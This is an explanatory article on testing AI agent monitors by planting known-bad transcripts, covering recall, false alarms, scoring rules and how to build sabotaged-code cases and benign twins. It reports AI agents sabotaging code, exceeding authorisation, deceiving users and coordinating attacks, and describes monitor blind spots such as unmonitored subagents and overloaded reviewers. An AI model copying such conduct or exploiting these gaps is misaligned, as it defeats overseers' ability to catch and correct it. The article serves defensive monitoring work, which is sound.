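# Measuring how much an AI monitor catches by planting known-bad examples

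## Why monitors are tested with planted cases

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by taking actions, such as reading files, running commands and fetching web pages, and choosing its next step from the results. AI companies sell these agents and also use them for their own work, including safety research and training new models, where an agent that misbehaved could do lasting damage. Some companies therefore run a monitor alongside the agent, which is a system, usually another AI model, that reads the agent's activity and scores it or flags it for suspicion. The monitor reads a transcript, the record of one agent run: the messages, the commands the agent issued (its "tool calls"), the outputs and, where available, the reasoning the agent wrote before it acted.

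Many monitors check an AI agent's actions after they are finished. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes this process in its 2026 analysis *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*. Monitors go through transcripts of the actions and flag the suspicious ones. Human reviewers then read those, judge whether the activity is concerning and decide how to respond. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about this kind of monitoring. Anthropic has since extended its monitoring to most internal use of its frontier agents, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

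Other monitors check an action before it runs and can block it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting called auto mode in which a monitor, instead of the user, approves risky commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning the parallel versions of a project that programmers keep for separate changes. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern that matched some of them and issued a command to delete those. In auto mode, the monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. It first makes a quick yes-or-no decision about whether to block the command, leaning towards blocking. If the answer is yes, it checks the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. Anthropic wants this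 command blocked because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

Some monitors return a score instead of a yes or no. Such a monitor might score the branch deletion 85 out of 100 and an ordinary bug fix 4. The developer then picks a threshold, and the monitor flags anything that scores above it.

### Recall, false alarms and rarity

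Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 transcripts, 100 of which are actually bad. Suppose also that somebody knows which 100, although this never happens in practice.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Innocent | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,079 | 98,921 | 100,000 |

Four quantities come out of these invented counts:

- Recall is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags: 80 of 100, or 80%. Some authors call it the true-positive rate, and others report its complement, the false-negative or miss rate, here 20%.
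- The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags: 999 of 99,900, or 1%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that are really bad: 80 of 1,079, or 7.4%.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is really bad: 100 of 100,000, or 0.1%.

The list leaves out accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, because it is misleading when bad cases are rare. The monitor in the table classifies 98,981 transcripts correctly, for an accuracy of 98.98%. A program that never flags anything would score higher, at 99.9%, because it would classify all 99,900 innocent transcripts correctly while catching none of the bad ones.

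Precision depends on the base rate, while recall and the false-positive rate do not. With recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b,

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b)).

If bad transcripts become ten times rarer and the monitor doesn't change, recall stays at 80% and the false-positive rate at 1%. But the monitor now flags 8 bad transcripts and roughly 1,000 innocent ones, so precision falls to 0.8%. A test set can therefore contain as many bad cases as innocent ones without distorting recall or the false-positive rate. Precision on such a set means little for live traffic until someone recalculates it with a realistic base rate.

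*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) used balanced sets of this kind. For each of three benchmarks, models judged 50 samples in which an agent had made a decision its user should hear about and 50 in which it had not. Given the raw record on one benchmark, GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 64% of the first group and 28% of the second as warranting disclosure, so about 70% of its alarms were real. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same two rates would produce about one real case in every 440 alarms. On another benchmark, the model caught 90% of the first group but also flagged 88% of the second, so the higher catch rate does not show that it was better at telling the two groups apart.

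A recall figure is close to worthless without a false-positive rate beside it. Reviewers also need to know the precision, because it determines how much of their reading is wasted. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026), a study of detectors for data leaks by agents, considers recall, false alarms and precision separately for any given threshold. In its test, 24% of the flagged calls were real leaks, and that share would fall if leaks were rarer than in the test episodes.

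### Why ordinary traffic does not give recall

A developer who runs a monitor on live work sees only the "Flagged" column of the table. Reviewers can read the 1,079 flagged transcripts, find that 80 are bad and compute precision. But they cannot compute recall, because that requires the total number of bad transcripts, and the 20 missed ones are among 98,921 transcripts that nobody has opened.

Reading a random sample of the transcripts a monitor did not flag is a workable way to find what it misses when faults are common. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) used a language model to extract episodes in which coding agents had gone against what developers wanted. Two annotators then rated how completely the model had covered 30 real sessions, on a scale from 0 (valid episodes missed) to 2 (all captured), and the mean was 1.77. Thirty sessions were enough for a rough answer because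 the faults were common. With the counts in the table, by contrast, a reader would have to go through almost 5,000 unflagged transcripts, on average, to find each missed case.

The most serious cases are much rarer than that. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, involving seven runs, in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The company had searched about 481 million transcripts, so the seven known runs amount to roughly one in 69 million. One incident dated from January but was found only in August, because an earlier search had missed the set of transcripts containing it. The large search found all four incidents again and nothing else of similar severity. That is reassuring up to a point, but the search was itself a kind of monitor, and we don't know how many bad cases it would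 miss. An automated filter narrowed the transcripts to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed.

Finding no cases is no easier to interpret. OpenAI reported that it found no cases of the highest severity in five months of monitoring its internal coding agents. That could mean either that none occurred or that the monitor missed them.

Another method is to collect bad cases that people noticed by other means and check whether the monitor flags them too. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this shows little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour. The objection is sound, because people tend to report what is easy to see, which is probably also easy for a monitor to find. Such cases are also scarce. For auto mode, Anthropic gathered 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent took a dangerous step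 beyond what the user had authorised. They came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards.

### What planting supplies

A planted case is an example known to be bad because someone made it that way, used to test whether a monitor flags it. If a developer plants 200 cases and the monitor flags 170, recall on those cases is 85%, and the developer can study the 30 misses. Older fields have used the same method. Software engineers have seeded programs with deliberate errors, and airport authorities have projected images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

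Planting can also expose a failure that doesn't show in the system's ordinary output. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026) describes a test of financial auditing agents on 120 synthetic bundles of audit documents, with errors injected in a controlled way. The results for 100 injected errors were statistically indistinguishable from those for clean documents. Nobody could have established this with real paperwork, because the number of errors in it is unknown.

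The planted cases used to test monitors of AI agents fall broadly into three kinds, though one transcript can belong to several. Sabotaged code appears to do the requested job but contains deliberate damage. For example, an agent asked to speed up a program for safety tests also changes the scoring so that dangerous results score too low. A policy violation is an action that breaks a rule about what the agent may access or change, or where it may send data. Anthropic's log includes a real incident that such cases can be modeled on, in which an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other access tokens. In a deceptive transcript, the agent misleads the person it works for, for instance by reporting that all tests passed when the recorded output shows failures.

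A synthetic attack is a planted case that imitates what a misaligned or misused AI might do. Language models now write many of these. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 synthetic transcripts in which agents sabotage research, open data without authorisation or copy out a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). One model wrote the transcripts, a second checked whether they looked realistic, and they were revised until they passed.

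### Two ways to run the test

The easier procedure is to assemble a fixed set of transcripts, label each as bad or innocent, run the monitor over the set and count how many of each it flags. This is called an offline test, which is different from "offline monitoring", where the monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted. A developer can repeat the test whenever the monitor changes and can compare rival monitors on identical material. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends choosing a monitor this way, by having several leading models and human experts write different instructions for the monitoring model, scoring each version on synthetic transcripts and keeping the best. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, built the cases for the experiment in its *Progress Report* (2026) from live agents. The agents attempted a second task alongside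 an ordinary one from METR's existing task suite, and another model reviewed their actions and flagged any agent it judged to be pursuing something extra. METR then compared detection across pairings of stronger and weaker agents and monitors.

The other procedure plants cases in the live system, where they pass with real traffic through the monitor and any later filters and human reviewers. An offline test of the monitor alone cannot reveal that a tenth of the company's agents run on machines the monitor does not cover, that a later filter discards good flags, or that reviewers are tired. GovAI notes that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those attacks get through the later filters to a human reviewer.

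An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows how much the people approving commands matter. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment rather than live work. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the company replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. A set of labelled transcripts would have been enough to measure that 89%, but the decline in human attention appeared only because the dangerous command arrived in the middle of a working session.

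### Recall on planted cases and recall on real ones

Both procedures measure recall on planted cases, but the developer wants to know recall on real ones. The two can differ even when every label is correct and the sample is large.

A monitor's recall on a test set can differ from its recall on real bad cases, partly because the mix of misconduct differs. Recall over all real bad cases is a weighted average, the sum of w·r over every kind of misconduct, where r is recall on that kind and w is its share of real bad cases. A monitor that flags 95% of data thefts and 60% of sabotaged code has 77.5% recall on a test set split evenly between the two. If nine in ten real cases are sabotage and the rest are data theft, its recall on real cases is 63.5%. The test's designer chooses the weights, and for grave misconduct has hardly any real cases to base them on. The values of r are also uncertain,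 since planted sabotage may be cruder or odder than real sabotage.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show how much a monitor's miss rate can differ between test sets. The full monitor missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts at data theft and 17% of the 52 real overeager actions. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number". The two sets contain different harms, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of planting, but a reader who saw only the synthetic result would have overestimated the monitor.

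Although careless planted cases will make a monitor look better than it is in daily use, cases designed to be hard may make it look worse. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, injected synthetic attacks into real coding transcripts to look for weak points in auto mode. After Anthropic strengthened the monitor, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were built to find failures and were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

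There is still little evidence that success on planted cases carries over to real ones. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring*, monitors developed on synthetic transcripts also detected scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own goal, in a separate and more realistic set of test runs, but those runs were also staged. Anthropic's September assessment used real incidents, replaying three of the four cases through part of the company's offline monitoring. The monitor would have flagged two. It would probably have missed the third and most worrying, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, because it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions there. Three incidents are far too few to estimate how often the monitor catches real cases.

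## Deciding what counts as a catch and what counts as a miss

Suppose a planted transcript shows an agent copying a customer database to an outside server. The monitor flags the transcript 40 minutes after the copy finishes, and a second filter then discards the flag as a false alarm. One developer might count this as a catch because the monitor flagged it, while another might count it as a miss because the data was already gone and nobody was alerted. They would report different recall for the same system. A developer should therefore write down the scoring rules before building any cases, since it is easy to choose rules that make the monitor look good after seeing the results.

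### Which harms, and how grave

The rules start with a list of harms. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, a set of coding-agent transcripts for testing how promptly monitors notice misconduct, use six categories:

- sending data out without permission
- gaining access rights that the task doesn't call for
- using computing resources without authorisation
- planting malicious code in software that others will install
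- destroying data or systems irreversibly
- leaving a hidden way back in

A monitor's measured catch rate can change substantially depending on which actions count as bad. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and Auto-review approves or denies its requests to act outside it. On synthetic prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, the monitor denied 99.3% of cases in three categories of harm. When destructive deletions and data tampering were added, the figure fell to 90.2%. According to the paper, Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because it judged them not serious enough, and researchers often agreed. If so, some of those cases should not have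 counted as bad, but a developer who decides that only after seeing the misses can explain away almost any of them.

Each entry on the list also has to mention authorisation. "Deletes files" is too broad, because Auto-review is meant to approve risky actions that the user has explicitly requested. "Deletes files the user did not ask it to delete" is better, but hard cases remain. Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) lists the question of what it means for a user to authorise an action as one of the problems monitor developers face.

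Recall needs to be reported separately for each level of severity. If a test contains 90 minor violations and 10 grave ones, and the monitor flags 88 of the minor and 4 of the grave, overall recall is 92% but recall on the grave violations is 40%.

The severity rating may also decide who looks at a flag. SecurityBrief New Zealand, a trade publication, reported that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in five months of OpenAI's internal monitoring and went to specialist teams for review. In a system like that, a monitor can flag a planted password theft and still fail by rating it as trivial. The rule for counting a catch should therefore set a minimum rating for each harm, such as 7 on a scale of 1 to 10.

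### The unit of scoring

The unit of scoring is the thing the developer labels as bad or innocent and then checks for a flag. It can be a single action, a turn (everything the agent does between one user message and the next), a whole transcript, or the combined activity of a group of agents.

Suppose a monitor judges every action separately. The developer gives it 100 planted transcripts from 25 groups of four agents, and each transcript contains five harmful actions spread over two turns. These invented results all describe the same run of the same monitor:

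| Unit | Bad units | Units with a harmful action flagged | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 500 | 200 | 40% |
| Turn | 200 | 110 | 55% |
| Transcript | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Group of four agents | 25 | 24 | 96% |

Because one flag is enough to count a whole unit as flagged, larger units give the monitor more chances to catch bad behavior and more chances to raise a false alarm. If it flags 0.1% of innocent actions and its errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of innocent transcripts that are 200 actions long, and about 55% of innocent groups of four such transcripts. Reporting recall per transcript with a false-positive rate per action would make the monitor look far better than it is.

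Auto-review's published results count catches in more than one way. On MonitoringBench, a benchmark for monitors, Trębacz and colleagues counted a transcript as caught if Auto-review would have rejected any action in it, which gave a catch rate of 96.1%. On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, they measured the share of cases correctly denied, which was 90.3%. Because the counting rules differ, readers can infer little from the gap between these figures about which kind of misconduct is harder to catch. The any-action rule, as they describe it, would also count a bad transcript as caught if Auto-review rejected only a harmless action in it.

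Another weakness of scoring by action is that some harm exists only in the sequence of actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company saw while using a long-running model internally and that its earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI wrote that each step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole trajectories. Such a case is hard to score by action because there may be no single action to label as bad.

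Sometimes even a whole transcript is too small a unit for counting catches and misses. METR (2026) investigated an attack by OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them later joined the attack. A monitor that flagged seven of those 700 would have had 1% recall per transcript, but it would still have revealed the attack. The group is therefore the better unit for deciding whether anyone would have noticed. Testing at the group level takes more resources, though, because a staged attack with hundreds of agents yields only one result.

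The best default is to count catches and misses by the unit that somebody acts on, which is the action for a monitor that blocks commands and the transcript for one that sends transcripts to reviewers.

### From the first flag to a correct decision

A flag is often only the start of the process. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes an AI company's pipeline in which an automated monitor runs first, a later stage filters and summarises its output, and a small team reads tens of cases a week. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50. Little is lost if the steps in between reliably pick out the worst cases, but Anthropic has not extensively tested its summarising and human review steps.

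A developer can count a catch at the first flag, after the later filters, on arrival at a human reviewer or when the reviewer makes the correct decision. End-to-end recall uses the last of these and also counts bad cases that the monitor never read. Suppose 1,000 bad cases occur:

| Stage | Share that gets through | Bad cases left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitored | 90% | 900 | 100 |
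| Flagged by the monitor | 95% | 855 | 45 |
| Kept by the second filter | 80% | 684 | 171 |
| Recognised by the reviewer | 70% | 479 | 205 |

End-to-end recall is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.479, or about 48%. A company that published only the monitor's recall would report 95%, and the monitor is the stage that loses the fewest cases. A perfect monitor would raise end-to-end recall only to about 50%, whereas a reviewer who recognised 90% of cases instead of 70% would raise it to about 62%.

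This multiplication is valid only if each rate is conditional on the stages before it:

end-to-end recall = P(monitored) × P(flagged, given monitored) × P(kept, given flagged) × P(recognised, given kept).

The probabilities refer to bad cases, which matters most for coverage. Monitoring 90% of traffic means monitoring 90% of bad cases only if misconduct is spread in the same way as traffic. If half of the misconduct happened in the unmonitored 10%, end-to-end recall in the example would fall to about 27%. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that high coverage within one category of activity can leave important gaps elsewhere, and cites METR's finding that Anthropic's internal monitoring missed calls to subagents, the helpers an agent launches. Auto-review is designed to check only some actions. In an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use, only 720 of 10,000 actions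 reached it. The rest ran inside the sandbox, and Auto-review's recall figures don't cover harm done there.

### Why separately measured rates mislead

If the same planted cases are hard for the monitor, the second filter and the reviewer, testing each one separately on the full set and multiplying the results gives the wrong overall figure.

Suppose half the planted cases are obvious and half are subtle, and ignore coverage. Each of the three stages, tested alone, passes on every obvious case and 60% of the subtle ones, so each scores 80%. Multiplying the three scores gives 51%. But in the real pipeline, the monitor removes many of the subtle cases before they reach the filter. Out of 100 cases, the monitor passes on 50 obvious and 30 subtle ones. The filter keeps 68 of those 80 (85%), and the reviewer recognises about 61 of the 68 (89%). End-to-end recall is therefore 61%, ten points higher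 than the separate tests implied. It would be 80% if all three stages missed exactly the same cases, and 50% if their misses overlapped as little as possible.

The error in this example makes the pipeline look worse overall than it is. It also hides how badly the pipeline does on subtle cases, which may be the ones the developer cares about most. Only 22% of subtle cases get through all three stages.

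The error goes in the opposite direction for safeguards that work in parallel, where a catch by either one is enough. Suppose half the cases in a set are subtle, and two monitors each miss 40% of those and none of the others, so each misses 20% of the whole set. Even if the monitors fail independently on the subtle cases, 16% of those escape both, which is 8% of the whole set. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give an estimate of only 4%.

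Combining two detectors can catch less than either one alone. Felicia and colleagues tested a set of 847 pattern-matching rules and a language model that judged each step. Of 108 bad transcripts, the rules alone flagged 86.1% and the language model alone flagged 95.4%. In the combined version, the rules decided the steps they could classify with confidence, and only the uncertain steps went to the language model. Recall fell to 75.9%, presumably because the rules cleared some harmful steps that the language model would have flagged.

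The safest procedure is to send the same planted cases through every stage in order and count how many come out at the end. Pistillo and colleagues propose a measure of this kind, the share of planted flaws that get past both the monitors and the human reviewers. GovAI wants companies to report the later stages too. Counting the cases that remain after each stage also gives the conditional rates, which show the developer where cases are lost.

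### Setting a deadline

A flag raised after the harm is done may help an investigation, but it can't prevent that harm. Pistillo and colleagues divide the delay into the time from the agent's action to the flag, from the flag to human review, and from review to a remedy. Their example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed, in which an agent reached an external chatbot. The monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the run until 2.5 hours after that. With a one-hour deadline, this incident counts as a catch if the deadline is for raising the flag or starting the review, but as a miss if it is for stopping the agent.

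A developer should also measure the delay before detection from the harmful action rather than from the end of the interaction. In the pipeline that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* describes, human review comes about 30 minutes after the interaction ends. If an agent works for ten hours and steals data in the first hour, the review comes more than nine hours after the theft.

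Delays also depend on how busy the reviewers are. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags for a team that handles about 50 a week. The backlog would take almost two years to clear at that pace, although they accept that a company could speed up in an emergency. Delays measured in a quiet week may therefore be a poor guide to delays in an emergency.

*StepShield* measures time in steps of the agent's work. Felicia and colleagues marked the first harmful step in each bad transcript and counted a detection as timely if the first flag came at that step or up to three steps later. The first flag met this deadline in 23% of the bad transcripts that the pattern-matching rules caught and 89% of those that the language model caught. The two monitors' recall scores were within ten points of each other, but multiplying recall by these shares shows that the rules caught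 about 20% of all bad transcripts in time and the language model about 85%.

Most of the rules' flags came too early, before the agent had done anything wrong. Felicia and colleagues give no credit for these, which seems right, since the same rules also flagged 77.8% of the matched innocent transcripts. An early flag is harder to dismiss when the agent has already started preparing the harm. Apollo Research asks whether a blocking monitor should step in when a risky change is introduced or when it is executed or published, and evaluators need to decide this for each harm in their scoring rules. A three-step allowance is also too generous for some harms. A database is gone as soon as the delete command runs, so only a flag before then should count.

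### Attacks that fail

When a developer prompts a model to misbehave during a live task, the model will cause the harm in some runs, try and fail in others, and never try in the rest. One way to identify the completed attacks is to make the harm a second task, as in METR's set-up. Apollo Research notes that code can then check whether the agent completed it. Somebody still has to read the remaining runs to separate failed attempts from runs with no attempt.

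Suppose 200 such runs produce the following invented results:

| Outcome of the run | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harm achieved | 120 | 78 |
| Attempted but failed | 50 | 45 |
| Never attempted | 30 | 2 |

Recall is 65% (78 of 120) if only attacks that achieved their harm are counted, and 72% (123 of 170) if failed attempts are included. Treating all 200 runs as bad gives 62.5%, which is a mistake because it counts the monitor as missing an attack when it correctly didn't flag a run where no attack was attempted.

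Failed attempts are easier to catch in this example, and may be in practice too if they leave error messages and repeated tries in the transcript. Counting only completed attacks would then lower recall. It could instead raise recall if the failed attempts stopped early and left little to see. Recall on completed attacks shows how much damage would get past the monitor, while recall on all attempts shows how often the company would learn that its model had tried to attack. The developer also needs a rule for partial attacks, such as an agent copying two of five secret files. It can set the minimum harm that counts as success and report the cases below it as attempts.

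If a monitor can block actions, counting only completed attacks leaves its best catches, the attacks it stopped, out of its score. The developer should first run the attacks with blocking switched off, note which ones cause the intended harm, and then test the monitor on those.

A single block may not prevent the harm, because the agent can carry on. Trębacz and colleagues report that after a denial, Codex finds an acceptable alternative in more than half of cases. Developers want this in ordinary work, but in a planted attack the agent may try again and succeed. The developer should therefore let the run continue after the block and count a catch only if the harm never happens.

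## Building planted cases and proving their labels

Scoring rules define a bad case. The developer then has to make cases that meet the definition and collect evidence that they do.

### Sabotaged code, step by step

Suppose a developer wants a case in which an agent sabotages a small program that adds up the monthly electricity use of each building at a school.

The developer starts with a real, innocent task that an agent has already completed, such as making a program run faster. Real tasks come with ordinary clutter, like a vague request or a failed first attempt, which is tedious to invent. Before changing anything, the developer runs the program's existing tests several times, since a test that sometimes fails on unchanged code would make the later results hard to interpret.

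Next, the developer specifies the harm in a sentence that a program can check: for building 7 and no other, the reported total is 10% below the sum of the meter readings. A vaguer specification, such as "The totals become unreliable", could be disputed later. The specification also states that nobody asked for this adjustment, because the same line of code would be legitimate if the school had requested a 10% deduction for building 7's solar panels.

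The developer then inserts the harm into the agent's change and edits the rest of the transcript to match. If the agent reopens the file ten steps later, the output has to show the altered code. If the agent prints the totals, the output has to show the wrong total for building 7.

Two kinds of test now establish what the altered program does. The visible tests, which came with the task, must still pass. A hidden test, which neither the agent nor the monitor sees, compares the totals with the readings and reports whether the specified harm occurred. The developer runs both on three versions of the program and should get these results:

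| Version | Visible tests | Faster than before | Hidden test finds the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | Pass | – | No |
| Innocent speed-up | Pass | Yes | No |
| Sabotaged speed-up | Pass | Yes | Yes |

If the hidden test finds harm in the original program, the test is faulty. If the sabotaged version fails the visible tests, a monitor might flag it only because the work is broken. SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks for testing agents and monitors, uses automatic checkers both for the hidden harm and for the visible work.

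The innocent speed-up is the benign twin. It should match the sabotaged version in length, layout and comments, so that only the harm differs. Without it, a monitor that flagged every change to an accounting program would get a perfect score. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built larger groups of this kind to train a monitor that checks actions before they run. Each group contains a transcript with one designated unsafe action and two branches that are identical up to that point. In one branch the agent declines the action, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task safely. In a separate innocent transcript, the agent uses the same tools for an ordinary job, so the monitor can't learn to treat the tools themselves as a sign of danger.

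Twins can reveal false alarms, which recall doesn't measure. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, copied harmful transcripts up to the agent's first harmful commitment and added a refusal there. With most of the models tested, monitors instructed to judge the agent's actions still flagged 28–48% of these copies. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false alarms because the agent never acts on the harm. A company that also wants harmful requests flagged would count them differently, so the scoring rules need to cover refusals.

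The developer also has to remove anything that reveals the label without being part of the harm, such as a file named "sabotage_test", a comment explaining the trick, or the prompt that told a model to misbehave. Differences in length are easier to overlook. Pramod and colleagues built a harder set by mixing innocent requests into harmful tasks. Its harmful transcripts averaged 42 messages, compared with 30 for the harmful transcripts in the main set and 28 for the innocent ones. They compared the harder set with the same innocent transcripts, so length alone gave some information about the label. The generating model also left tool outputs empty more often in long transcripts, so 79 of the harder set's 582 transcripts failed a completeness check at first and had to be repaired. The developer should clean a planted case and its innocent twin in the same way, because a difference in cleaning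 could also reveal the label.

Finally, a second person checks the label. They first read the planted case and its twin in random order, without labels, and write down any harm they find. They then see the specification and the hidden test's results, and judge whether the harm is real, unauthorised and serious enough to count. If the reviewer misses the sabotage at first, that only shows that it is subtle. The label is in doubt if they still disagree with it after seeing the evidence.

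*DreamGuard* (2026), which studies a monitor that checks proposed actions, marked the first hazardous step in each unsafe transcript. Where no reliable label existed, GPT-5.1 suggested one, two people reviewed it independently, and the team settled any disagreements. The rules required a concrete hazard, so an action that was only sensitive or only looked unsafe did not count. If a transcript did not show clearly where the harm began, the team included it in the overall scores but not in the timing results.

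A second opinion from the same AI model is weaker evidence than it appears. Pramod and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 locate the first harmful commitment in each transcript after removing the attacker's stated goal and the existing labels. Two separate runs chose exactly the same message in 37 of 40 transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the same instructions, matched the original choice in only 27. Two runs of one model probably share many mistakes, so the agreement between different models is the more useful figure.

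### A payment outside the user's limits

Policy violations are often easier to prove. Suppose a user tells an agent to pay a hotel deposit of no more than $400, and the agent pays $450. The developer can make this case from an innocent transcript of a $380 payment by changing the amount and correcting the confirmation message and remaining balance to match, keeping the original as the benign twin.

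The payment is a violation because the instructions set a $400 limit before it was made, no later message raises that limit, and the simulated bank account shows a $450 payment. The developer should also check that the monitor receives the message containing the limit. If it doesn't, the payment is still a violation, but the developer should count the resulting miss separately because the monitor lacked that message.

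Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, made cases like this from innocent transcripts in which an agent reads a user's emails and pays back her friends. In some cases the agent paid the wrong person, and in others it drew on a budget the user had ruled out. They produced the benign twins by removing the inserted violation or reversing the swap, and people reviewed a subset of the results.

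### Four ways to make a case

Editing a finished transcript, as in both examples above, takes little effort and gives the developer precise control, but the result can be unrealistic, especially when the edits are large. Yang and colleagues lengthened their transcripts by inserting blocks of email and file searches. In the longest transcripts, those of 50,000 tokens (word fragments) or more, the insertions made up over half the text for three of the four kinds of violation.

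Another method is to give a live agent a hidden side task along with its ordinary one, as METR did. *Monitor Red Teaming*, a collection of such runs, includes office tasks with and without a malicious side task. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) took 25 runs of each kind, all by Claude Sonnet 4 and of similar length, and had monitors rate them. The agent really carries out the steps, so they fit together without editing, but it misbehaves because it was instructed to.

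A developer can instead train a model to misbehave, so there is no instruction to hide. This takes more resources, and the model may learn only a narrow behavior. For example, a model trained to insert a flaw whenever it sees a certain phrase produces real flaws, but they may look nothing like the ones a model pursuing a goal would insert.

Replaying a recorded incident means running the monitor on the transcript of something that actually happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with incidents involving their own models. No other method gives more realistic cases, but there are very few incidents to replay.

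As a compromise, Pramod and colleagues started with recorded test runs in which a tool had returned a malicious instruction to the agent. Leading models had mostly refused to obey, so there were few successful attacks. The researchers kept the beginning of each run and had Gemma 4, an open model from Google, write endings in which the agent obeyed or refused. This produced 2,828 transcripts from 947 combinations of user task and attack. In these endings, however, Gemma wrote both the agent's actions and the tools' replies, and no tools actually ran.

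| Method | Cost | Realism | Certainty of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing a benign transcript | Low, though each edit must be consistent throughout | Good for small edits, poor for large ones | High if a test confirms the harm |
| Hidden side task | Moderate: needs a working environment and many runs | Real actions, prompted motive | High for completed harm, lower for partial attempts |
| Training a model to misbehave | High: needs training and checks on what the model learned | Unprompted, but possibly a narrow habit | High for the harm, low for the motive |
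| Replaying an incident | Low per replay, but investigating the incident is expensive | Highest | High if investigators established what happened |

A developer who can use only one method should usually start with small edits to real transcripts, because the label is easy to prove and making the twin takes almost no extra work. Side tasks work better for harms that take many steps, because a hand-edited transcript would soon become inconsistent.

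### How StepShield was made

Felicia and colleagues produced paired cases in bulk for *StepShield*, the source of the timing results in the previous section. They began with 127 incident patterns. Some came from agents that team members had seen misbehave in real machine-learning work, and others came from public catalogues of attack techniques, software vulnerabilities and AI failures. The team broke each pattern down into a legitimate task, a violation and the smallest action that counts as that violation.

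GPT-4o and Claude 3 then wrote the transcripts. For each pair, a model wrote a clean version of the task, then a "rogue" version with instructions to go wrong at a particular step. Transcripts were 3 to 20 steps long, and the violation could begin anywhere from the second step to the second-to-last. The clean versions match their rogue versions less closely than the benign twins described above match theirs, because the model wrote each transcript separately and even the steps before the violation differ in wording.

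Automated checks tested whether the code was syntactically valid and whether the violation appeared at the marked step. A separate model then classified each transcript, and people examined the ones where it disagreed with the label. It is unclear how many others they read. Experts reviewed every transcript according to the paper's main text, but only the disputed ones and a 20% sample of the rest according to its appendix. Reviewers agreed well on where the violation began, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect). However, the reviewers were authors on the paper, and the procedure includes no hidden test to show that the harm would have worked.

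The collection has 9,429 transcripts, of which 1,278 are for training. The main test set has 7,935, made up of 639 rogue transcripts, their 639 clean partners and 6,657 other innocent ones, so 8.1% are rogue. Felicia and colleagues call this rate realistic and even conservative, because other benchmarks report higher failure rates. But those benchmarks include tests designed to provoke harm, so their rates are a poor guide to ordinary traffic.

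The recall figures in the previous section come from a smaller set of 108 rogue and 108 clean transcripts, based on incident patterns that the team had not used to develop the detectors. Here they are with the false-positive rates and a fourth detector, ConstraintGuard:

| Detector | How it works | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| StaticGuard | 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% |
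| ConstraintGuard | 23 categories of behavioural rules | 24.1% | 25.0% |
| LLMJudge | GPT-4.1-mini judges each step | 95.4% | 5.6% |
| HybridGuard | Text patterns first, GPT-4.1-mini for uncertain steps | 75.9% | 44.4% |

Felicia and colleagues use the 8.1% rate only to calculate precision. If 8.1% of transcripts were rogue, about 60% of LLMJudge's alarms would be real, compared with 9% of StaticGuard's.

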